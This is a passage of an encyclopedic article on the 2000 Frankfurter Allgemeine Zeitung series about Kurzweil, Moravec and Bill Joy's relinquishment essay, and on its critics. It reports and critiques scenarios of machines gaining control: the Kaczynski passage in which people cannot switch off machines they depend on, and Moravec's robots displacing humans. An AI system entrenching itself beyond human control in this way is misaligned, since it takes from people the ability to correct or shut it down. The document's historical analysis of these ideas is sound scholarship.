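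Brockman introduced the manifesto on Edge on 10 July, writing that it had caused a stir in German intellectual circles and that Schirrmacher had brought Joy, Kurzweil, Venter and others to the forefront of public discussion within a few weeks. As Schirrmacher's partner in the project, Brockman had an interest in calling it a success. Stalder had no such interest, but he also thought that Kurzweil's book had woken up the German feuilleton, which he found sad. Both were describing what editors printed, so their comments don't show what readers came to believe.

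Edge also published replies to Schirrmacher, several of which disputed his picture of Germany. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, found Germany more alert than most countries and mentioned two German film teams recording the construction of a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. Sebastian Schnitzenbaumer, head of a Munich software company, called the essay a bit biased because it left out the new German entrepreneurs. Kai Krause, a German-born software designer who had spent much of his career in California, objected to the claim that several hundred million people had stopped thinking.

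The most awkward reply for Schirrmacher came from Clifford Pickover, a researcher at IBM who largely accepted his thesis. Pickover had heard that *The Physics of Immortality*, in which the physicist Frank Tipler argues that computers will one day resurrect the dead, had sold quite well in Germany. If so, many Germans were willing to read about technological immortality before the FAZ took it up. The sales claim is hearsay, though, and people who bought the book may not have believed it. The replies are also a poor sample of opinion, since none of those in the July mailing came from the literary intellectuals Schirrmacher had accused.

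In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, the journalist Kreye (2018) counted Schirrmacher among the first intellectuals to ask how science and technology were transforming society. That is fair if it refers to newspaper editors, but Weizenbaum had been asking the question in German since the 1970s.

### Joy's warning, 6 June

Two weeks after the manifesto, the FAZ printed *Warum die Zukunft uns nicht braucht*, a slightly abridged translation of Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which the American magazine Wired had published in April. According to Hermes's *Avantgarde spielen* (2000), Schirrmacher introduced the translation on the front page.

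Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had cofounded Sun Microsystems, written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessors. According to Wired's note on Joy, he had also cochaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology research.

Joy dated his fears to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who thought that people could not turn into robots because robots could not be conscious. Joy had regarded sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it made him more uneasy.

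One passage in the book troubled him most. It supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases:

- If people let the machines decide, they will come to depend on them, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and turning off the machines would amount to suicide.
- If people keep control, it will belong to a small elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite may kill the rest, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them comfortable and harmless like domestic animals.

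Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and badly injured Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy found support for it in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec expected superior robots to displace people in a completely free market, as North American mammals had displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of the Panama land bridge rising. Robot firms would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could delay this by taxing the firms to support people and by passing laws that required robots to be "nice". Moravec saw this as a comfortable retirement for people, but Joy called it a "textbook dystopia".

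Joy had assumed that Moore's law would run into physical limits around 2010. In the summer of 1999 a physicist convinced him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". By the two men's own estimates of the brain's computing power, this would be sufficient only for Moravec's. Such a machine would perform about 10^15 calculations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate but only a twentieth of Kurzweil's. At the same rate of growth, machines would reach Kurzweil's figure six or seven years later.

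### Why replication, and why relinquishment

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large facilities. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building with single atoms and molecules) and robotics would require only knowledge, which put them within reach of small groups or even one person. Their products could also copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He knew from his work on networks that a self-copying program can at worst shut a network down, but a self-copying machine in the physical world could do far more harm. Joy took his worst case from the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, who had described artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days.

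This argument is stronger for some of the three technologies than for others. Engineered organisms already reproduced in 2000, and releasing an artificial plague, as Joy feared someone would, would have required no new scientific principle. Nobody had built a working nanorobot, let alone one that could copy itself.

Joy considered two other solutions before proposing his own. Emigrating to other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields would take too long to build and could be as dangerous as the threat. For example, Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy pointed out that it might attack the living world it was meant to protect.

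That left relinquishment, the proposal to give up developing technologies that are too dangerous. The German text that Brödner quotes is somewhat firmer than the original. Joy proposed "to limit development" of these technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The FAZ translated relinquishment as *Verzicht*, which means doing without something, and continued that we must forgo developing the technologies.

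Joy cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted a similar inspection system on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath and have the courage to report violations. He admitted that companies would resist, because they were developing the new technologies for profit and inspectors would need to see their secrets.

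The 1972 convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a large weapons programme going for years. Joy thought the new technologies were so dangerous because people could build them from knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. If he was right, a ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have very little to find.

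### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil replied in Wired that he and Joy had discussed the issue both publicly and privately, as the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* records. German readers could find his answer to the problem of replication in the later anthology of the series. According to Halfmann's summary in *Schlecht geträumt*, Kurzweil compared nanorobots to computer viruses, which have done damage but have also strengthened the "immune defences" of computer networks. He expected humanity to cope with nanotechnology in the same way, although it was far more dangerous.

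Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses works only if people survive the early failures and learn from them. Schirrmacher had mentioned the "love bug" in his manifesto, a virus that brought data networks to a standstill for a day. Afterwards people cleaned up their machines and carried on. If a replicating nanorobot behaved as Joy feared, there might be nobody left to improve the defences. Kurzweil's argument requires the first accidents to be small, but the comparison does not show that they would be.

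He had a better point about bans. Brödner, who agreed with him on almost nothing else, accepted his view that moratoria have never stopped the advance of knowledge. A supporter of relinquishment could answer that even a temporary delay is worthwhile because it gives people time to prepare. Joy could make less use of this answer than others might, because he had argued that building defences, the obvious preparation, was itself too dangerous.

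### Six pages of genome

The most conspicuous item in the series was about the human genome rather than intelligent machines. The FAZ filled six pages with the last sequence of the genome that Venter's company had decoded, printed in groups of six letters, with A, C, G and T standing for the four chemical building blocks of DNA. The newspaper noted above the sequence that Venter had sent the data at three o'clock the previous morning.

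Hermes gives the date as 27 July, almost certainly a slip for 27 June. *The Meaning of the Life Script*, a chapter on the race to read the genome, puts Venter's first complete assembly on 25 June, and the German chemists' society GDCh dates the rival teams' joint appearance to 26 June. Data that arrived early that morning would have gone into the next day's paper. The FAZ of 27 June also contained a full page by the German geneticist Hans Lehrach titled "more important than the moon landing", which a library catalogue lists as Lehrach (2000), in *Wichtiger als die Mondlandung*.

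The six pages were unreadable as ordinary text and held only a tiny part of a sequence of about three billion letters. By printing them, Schirrmacher treated a scientific result as a literary event. The decision also shows how broadly he understood his subject. Like Joy, he had joined genetics, nanotechnology and computing into a single revolution, so the commotion that summer was only partly about Kurzweil and Moravec. Readers who kept the genome issue as a souvenir did not necessarily have an opinion on machine intelligence.

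No dated FAZ article by Moravec or Kurzweil from that summer has come to light, so it is harder to establish what they wrote for the paper. The FAZ probably printed or interviewed Kurzweil, because Brockman named him among the thinkers whose ideas it had already presented by July, and the anthology quotes him at length. Moravec may have reached its readers mainly through Joy's quotations, if the abridged version kept them. Lehrach, who wrote about genes, is the only German scientist with a dated contribution in the surviving record.

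### The report from Dallas, 1 August

In *Beyond 2001*, Schirrmacher (2000) recounted how Joy's essay led him to Texas. He opened with mock relief, telling himself that Joy's worries were "nothing more than science fiction" and saying he was pleased to have found a rejoinder on the Internet. The rejoinder was *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* by Robert Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company near Dallas. "Ecophagy" means the eating of the environment, here by runaway nanorobots.

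In thirty pages of calculations, Freitas worked out how people could notice that such robots were spreading and what could stop them. He did not ask whether the robots were possible. One sign would be a warming planet, because machines that take apart and rebuild living matter give off heat. For comparison, he calculated the energy used by all the insects and birds on earth. He considered Joy's concerns legitimate and thought he was already working on the answer.

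Schirrmacher noticed how odd it was that two serious people were arguing about the control of a technology so remote that even "infancy" would be a premature word for it. Zyvex could move single atoms but could not yet place them precisely, and was still developing its tools, including tweezers half a millimetre long. Schirrmacher listed the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley among Freitas's patrons, but Smalley later argued publicly that self-replicating nanorobots were impossible. The disagreement between Joy and Freitas matters only if such robots can exist, and Schirrmacher left that question to "better informed colleagues".

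Schirrmacher was more interested in where the engineers' ideas came from. Freitas called himself a "dyed-in-the-wool Trekkie", and Joy had described watching *Star Trek* while his parents went bowling. Zyvex's owner, Jim Von Ehr, had just turned 50 and was impatient to see the future, even if he had to be frozen after death to do so. Schirrmacher compared this generation to Heinrich Schliemann, the German archaeologist who grew up on Homer and went looking for Troy. German intellectuals who read Joy despised the passage about his childhood reading and television. Schirrmacher thought they should have known better, since Germans had seen wars fought over models and images, and critics of literature and film were well placed to study what Hollywood had done to its viewers.

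This is a better argument for covering the subject in an arts section than any in the manifesto, because critics are competent to say what engineers want and where they learned to want it. Their answer would not show whether the engineers will succeed, since Schliemann found Troy but many others have searched for places they had read about and found nothing.

The series also included writers who were not famous. On 30 August Yudkowsky (2000), in *Article to appear in FAZ tomorrow*, told a mailing list that his *Transhuman AI and the Singularity* would appear the next day in a series on the future of technology. He was then a 20-year-old research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His message shows that the newspaper had accepted the article, but does not prove that it was published on that date.

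### The anthology

Schirrmacher collected the debate in *Die Darwin AG* ("Darwin Inc.", 2001). Its subtitle describes how nanotechnology, biotechnology and computers "dream the new human being". His introduction reused the manifesto's sentence about how far the technological elite reached back into the past.

Halfmann, a sociologist of technology in Dresden, describes the book as a record of the FAZ series and calls its contributors engineers and computer scientists. Besides Kurzweil and Joy, he quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, who thought that people already depended irreversibly on artificial intelligence. Brooks's examples were ordinary programs that translated reports, searched the Internet, checked credit applications and generated the worlds of films. None of these programs came near human intelligence, so they are not evidence for Kurzweil's dates, but they fit the Kaczynski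 passage that had frightened Joy, in which people hand over decisions one at a time because machines make them better.

Kiepenheuer & Witsch in Cologne published the book as a paperback original, two years after publishing *Homo S@piens*. The publisher stood to gain from renewed interest in Kurzweil, but nothing suggests that it helped start the series, and Schirrmacher had begun by mocking the title *Homo S@piens*.

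## Reviews and criticism of the books and the newspaper series, 2000 to 2001

The critics whose reviews survive included a labour researcher, a sociologist, a trainee lawyer and a few journalists. None of them accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts. Some attacked his theory of the mind, others attacked his picture of society, and several were angrier with the newspaper than with him. Their reviews show which objections educated readers could raise in 2000 and 2001, but not how common each objection was, since people who publish reviews are a small and opinionated part of the public.

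### Faster hardware and the problem of meaning

Brödner wrote the most thorough review, eight pages on the two German books of 1999, Joy's essay and an older book about nanotechnology. He thought he had heard such predictions before. In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and his colleague Allen Newell had forecast that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. None of this happened in that time.

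Brödner took his explanation from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Programs that manipulate symbols by rules do well on clearly structured problems, however complicated, because people can state the necessary knowledge explicitly. They do badly at common sense, acting in context and understanding ordinary language. Neural networks, which became popular again in the 1980s, were good at recognising patterns, but Brödner thought they failed at logical work with compound expressions.

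Brödner complained that Kurzweil wanted to combine both techniques with evolutionary algorithms but never said whether such different kinds of software could be connected. He found Moravec's argument even simpler. Moravec had written that computing power is to the mind what the locomotive is to the train. Brödner summed up both men's hopes as "MIPS and modus ponens", meaning millions of instructions per second and a rule of logic.

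Brödner's main objection was that neither author explained how to get from physics to semantics. He asked how a brain gives its patterns of excitation a meaning that fits the situation, how it learns to judge complicated situations, and how it produces consciousness. These are fair questions to put to someone who promises to build a mind. But Brödner also asserted that intelligence and consciousness rest on "far more powerful" preconditions than Kurzweil's, and he admitted in the same sentence that nobody knew exactly what they were. He therefore could not know that Kurzweil's methods fell short of them. He could show that Kurzweil had not proved his case, but not that it was false.

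The Hamburg weekly Die Woche had published a shorter version of the same objection the summer before. Edge's press archive (2000) lists the article as "Der Sieg der dritten Kultur" ("the victory of the third culture"), dated 31 July 2000, and names no author. The English text, Edge's *The Victory of the Third Culture* (2000), attributes Kurzweil's predicted dates to his love of his own calculator and his poor grasp of the "completely different architecture of the human mind".

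Chess computers had already shown, though, that a different architecture does not rule out the same abilities. The unnamed author also made the forecast more definite, writing that an average computer would have its own consciousness in 2029, whereas Kurzweil had expected a debate about machine consciousness to begin by then. Less than six weeks later, the magazine of the Berliner Zeitung printed a profile of Brockman with nearly the same passage on Kurzweil. The profile is translated in Edge's *Evangelist of Pop Science* (2000). The same person may well have written both articles, so it is safer to count them as one opinion.

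### How Brödner's judgements look in 2026

Several of Brödner's concrete judgements have aged badly. For example, he listed a telephone that translates conversations as people speak among Kurzweil's far-reaching but unproven claims. In January 2024 Samsung began selling a phone that translates calls, and Apple and Google followed in 2025. "Unproven" was still a reasonable word for such a product in 2001, but Brödner did not mention that German researchers had already made some progress towards it with Verbmobil, a project that the federal research ministry funded from 1993 to 2000. Their system translated spoken conversations about appointments and travel between German, English and Japanese.

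Brödner put machine understanding of language on the same list, and added that a computer can turn speech into text without understanding the sentences. In 2026, language models answer questions about long documents and write working programs from loosely worded requests. They make mistakes, but they handle context and everyday language, where he had found computers conspicuously weak. They are also neural networks, the technique he considered unfit for logic because of its "behaviourist nature".

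Simon's prediction that a computer would prove a new theorem also came true, decades late but before Brödner wrote. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that mathematicians had failed to solve.

Simon missed his 1968 deadline by at least 28 years, whether or not that theorem counts as important. Brödner was right about the deadline, but he treated the miss as a sign that the new forecasts were just as empty. A missed date is good evidence that the forecaster is bad at dates, but much weaker evidence about whether the predicted event will ever happen.

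His complaint about Kurzweil's three methods is more convincing as criticism of the book than as a doubt about the technology, because engineers later found ways to combine them. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models inside an evolutionary algorithm. Language models are based mainly on one of the three methods, neural networks, at a scale nobody could afford in 1999.

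Brödner also claimed that more computing power does not "in the least" produce more intelligence by itself. He was right in the literal sense that an idle supercomputer is no more intelligent than an idle pocket calculator. But neural networks improved enormously once engineers could train bigger ones on more data. Hardware was not sufficient, since better training methods and huge collections of text also mattered, but it contributed far more than Brödner allowed.

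His question about meaning and consciousness remains open. A model can use a word correctly in a new context, but philosophers still disagree about whether it means anything by the word, and there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. In one passage that Brödner quoted with scorn, Kurzweil wrote that computers would claim to have spiritual experiences and that people would believe them. This may come true even if no machine ever has an experience of any kind, because people could believe the claims anyway.

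### Moravec's last chapters and Joy's alarm

Brödner lost patience with the last two fifths of *Computer übernehmen die Macht*, which he called a jungle of "cyber-mysticism", with bridges into orbit and "wars of the mind" between robots in space. He judged it to be science fiction presented as science, and miserable even as fiction because nothing led up to the events. He thought real science fiction treated technology more plausibly.

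Brödner's criticism is unfair to the beginning of the story, where Moravec explains how competition between robot firms would end human work. A reader can examine that explanation and disagree with it. Brödner's criticism of the wars in space is stronger. A reader in 1999 had no way to judge whether they were likely, and how well Moravec told the story has no bearing on whether it will happen.

Brödner preferred the nanotechnology book, *Experiment Zukunft* (1994) by Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson, because it was soberer and discussed accidents and misuse in detail. But it barely explained how tiny computers would work and copy themselves. Since Kurzweil and Joy both relied on such devices, he concluded that their whole vision had a very weak basis. This is a strong objection to Joy's fear of runaway nanorobots, which nobody has built yet. It matters less for Kurzweil's date of 2020, which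 depended on the growth of ordinary computing and did not require self-copying machines.

Brödner therefore dismissed Joy's call for relinquishment as a "completely excessive panic reaction" to visions that could not be realised for a long time. He noted that Joy had classed genetic engineering as a similar danger, but Brödner did not discuss it, although an engineered germ was the most immediate of the dangers Joy described and did not require a nanocomputer.

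*Cyborgs, wollt ihr* (Ginthum, 2000), an essay for the legal magazine Forum Recht, had already pointed out the weakness in this kind of dismissal. Ginthum, a trainee lawyer in Potsdam, wrote that people can make themselves immune to the promises by pointing out that current technology does not yet deliver them, but that the darker side was already visible in the decoding of the genome and in research that uses up human embryos. Like Brödner, he dismissed Kurzweil's digital immortality, but he took Joy's warning seriously.

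Ginthum agreed with Joy that legal penalties would never stop unwanted research everywhere, and that people would also need an inner control. Joy had recommended love and compassion. Ginthum thought such appeals were taboo in Europe. Following the American writer Ken Wilber, he added that love alone is no safeguard, since the Nazis loved their families and their race. He wanted scientists to study how people develop from a self-centred outlook to an ethnic one, and then to one that includes everybody.

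Ginthum's proposal to raise people's moral level seems unlikely to address the danger Joy described. Joy feared technologies that a single person could use to kill millions, and raising the moral level of nearly everyone would still leave that one person. The proposal makes more sense for laboratories and companies, where many people have to cooperate and any of them might refuse or report what is going on.

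### Inevitability and the choices of society

In his review of September 2000, Stalder raised few technical doubts and found Kurzweil's engineering much less outlandish than Moravec's "space-conquering robots", but the theory of history around it annoyed him. Kurzweil wrote that evolution had "cleverly" created organisms that went on to invent a computing technology a million times faster than neurons. Stalder noted that this makes computer scientists both raw material for evolution, no different from amoebae, and the people who fulfil the planet's destiny.

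Stalder suspected that Kurzweil insisted on inevitability, consciously or not, in order to "claim credit and, at the same time, disclaim responsibility". Stalder could not know the motive, but the position is inconsistent either way, because if computers had to come, their inventors deserve no more praise than blame. Kurzweil could reply that only the general direction is fixed and that people still decide how and when each machine arrives. But then people can also decide badly, which gives critics a legitimate role. According to Stalder, the book gives them no such role and treats opposition as a misguided hatred of machines, which prosperity will keep harmless.

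Stalder compared the result to a religious prophecy with no day of judgement, in which engineers solve each problem separately and paradise is thirty years away. His example was the forecast that by 2029 the great majority of people would have food, shelter and security. In 2000 the world already grew enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people were undernourished. Better machines can increase the supply, but the forecast also depends on who owns them and who pays. Stalder found Kurzweil's social vision obtuse on such matters.

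The literary scholar Zons (2001), in *Die Zeit des Menschen* ("the time of man"), objected to prophecy itself. His introduction mentions the "nanotechnological prophets of the third culture" only in passing and with irony. He thought the task of the moment was to refuse to announce an end of human beings, whose time had not passed and was not about to come. This is more advice to writers than an argument about machines, because announcements don't determine whether machines improve.

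The Dresden sociologist Halfmann thought the engineers in *Die Darwin AG* were wrong to picture society as a collection of people, to which machines might one day be added. His essay on the book is undated but can't be earlier than the book itself, which came out in 2001. Halfmann followed a school of sociology which holds that society consists of communications, and that people take part only in particular roles, such as patient, pupil, worker or spouse. A company, for example, continues while its staff are asleep, and after they have retired and died.

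From this he drew an answer to Joy. A robot does not displace people by copying itself faster. It would have to be accepted in one role after another, and the decision lies with companies, courts and families. A court would have to treat it as capable of making a contract, and a family as capable of love. New technologies go through three stages, which Halfmann borrowed from the theory of evolution:

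1. Variation: inventors produce far more devices than society can use.
2. Selection: a device has to sell, and has to be compatible with law, regulation and morals.
3. Stabilisation: the device becomes standard. Very few get this far.

Halfmann expected even the most advanced nanorobots to play only a minor supporting role. He added that this was also a forecast and deserved as much suspicion as Kurzweil's.

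His account works well for machines that people buy and employ. It explains why years may pass before a capable machine is allowed to do a job, and why machines take over some tasks within an occupation and not others. It fails for the runaway replicators that frightened Joy most, because a replicator, like a virus, could kill people without having any recognised role, such as party to a contract.

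A second difficulty is Halfmann's assumption that selection by society would keep machines in minor roles. Companies select whatever gives better results, and in the Kaczynski passage that Joy quoted, people hand over their decisions to machines for this reason, one sensible step at a time. Social selection could therefore lead to the outcome that Halfmann thought it would prevent. He also argued that people and robots do not compete for the same resources, since robots consume electricity and people eat steak. But producing either takes land and energy, and Moravec had expected robot firms to drive up the prices of both resources.

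### The quarrel over the newspaper

Brödner used his strongest language against the FAZ. He welcomed in principle that the feuilleton was now covering computing, nanotechnology and genetics, which he considered eminently important. But he called it a public nuisance that the paper had given unworldly prophets of salvation and doom so much space without informed opposition. He wanted people from several disciplines to discuss what was feasible and what was desirable. He named as a model the part on consciousness research that ended a Der Spiegel series on the 21st century.

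The surviving articles mostly support his claim. Joy accepted that Kurzweil's future was feasible but disputed that it was desirable. Freitas, whose calculations Schirrmacher presented as a reply to Joy, left open whether anyone could build nanorobots. None of the known articles argues at length that machine intelligence would not arrive, but much of the series has not been found, and such an article may exist.

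Brödner was less fair about the six pages of genome sequence. He objected that the paper had presented the diagram of a structure as the "book of life", and asked what to think of a philologist who could not tell a picture from a text. But cells build proteins according to the sequence, three letters at a time, which is why biologists speak of a code. A fairer complaint would have been that the pages did not help readers understand what any of the letters did.

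While the series was still running, Hermes had attacked it in the left-wing Berlin weekly Jungle World. He noted that articles from the technology, science and business pages had moved into the arts section, which had also begun to print long interviews. He attributed this to the paper's taste for culture wars. In the historians' dispute of the 1980s, contributors to the FAZ had questioned whether the Holocaust was unique. He thought the paper's department for "dangerous thinking" had run short of material since then, and that the Internet had increased the competition for attention, so even an elegant conservative daily had to act rebellious.

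These criticisms are plausible, but every newspaper wants attention, whether its articles are good or bad. Schirrmacher also stayed with the subject long after that summer, which suggests that his interest was sincere. He published *Payback*, about the effects of the Internet on thinking, in 2009, and *Ego*, about computers and markets, in 2013.

Hermes had a better case when he accused the FAZ of hiding a decade of German discussion to make its series look new. Weizenbaum, the computer magazines and the art festivals had all taken up the subject in the 1990s. Hermes also objected that the series did not mention Donna Haraway, the American theorist who had put high technology to feminist uses. He mistook Kurzweil for an employee of Sun, Joy's company. This mistake barely weakens his argument, but it slightly supports Schirrmacher's claim that hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil.

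Hermes asked what such visions were doing in a feuilleton. He argued that if machines would soon pose and solve every problem, writing about art and literature would become a pastime for superfluous people. But he had just quoted Kurzweil's forecasts that people would normally make art together with machines by 2019 and that many leading artists would be machines by 2029, which are obvious subjects for the arts pages.

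The journalist Alan Posener continued the criticism in the daily *Die Welt* on 20 November, in an article translated in Edge's *How the slogan "The Third Culture" has become a runaway success* (2000). He called the third culture a literary agent's brand name. He argued that scientists cut off from the humanities do not notice how much their work depends on the spirit of its age, and that arts pages should therefore supply the history and philosophy that scientists leave out.

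Posener also reported that Schirrmacher, after criticism inside the FAZ, had changed his reasons from the excitement of the new science to the dangers of technology. The change cannot have been complete, since the paper had printed Joy's warning only two weeks after the manifesto. Posener quoted Brockman as saying that Schirrmacher's third culture was not the same as his own. In a letter, Brockman did not deny the remark but complained that it was quoted out of context, and he praised Schirrmacher for starting a serious debate among German thinkers.

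Schirrmacher had answered some of this criticism in advance. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2000) of 1 August, he admitted that there was something outlandish in the hopes and fears of Kurzweil, Joy and Freitas, but praised their "courage to take cognitive risks". That is a decent reason to publish speculative writers, provided that somebody checks what they write. The unnamed author in Die Woche rejected Kurzweil's dates but supported Schirrmacher on the larger issue, arguing that a classical education no longer helped anyone to understand cloning or the robots at MIT, and that the old circles of intellectuals would have to let scientists supply the material for a new picture of the world. The same author observed that American researchers put on a show partly because they compete for public money. Brödner, despite his anger, also wanted the feuilleton to cover these subjects, so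 the two sides disagreed less about holding the debate than about who should take part.

### Later judgements

No scholarly study of the debate itself has come to light. The books by Krüger and Seyringer discuss Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas, and later press comment has focused on Brockman. Perlentaucher's *John Brockman*, a collection of summaries from a German press review, credits Schirrmacher with popularizing the third culture, but by 2011 its editors were asking who still remembered the phrase. In 2019, after news that Edge had taken money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the critic Evgeny Morozov, himself a client of Brockman's, called the third culture a perfect shield for business interests. The charge against Edge is serious but doesn't bear on whether Kurzweil's forecasts were sound.

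In October 2025, the media scholar Martin Müller published a very critical essay in the FAZ that came closer to addressing the quarrel of 2000. He described Edge as a "counter-canon" that promised to settle questions from the humanities with concepts from natural science, and noted that the FAZ, and later the Süddeutsche Zeitung, had translated some of its articles.
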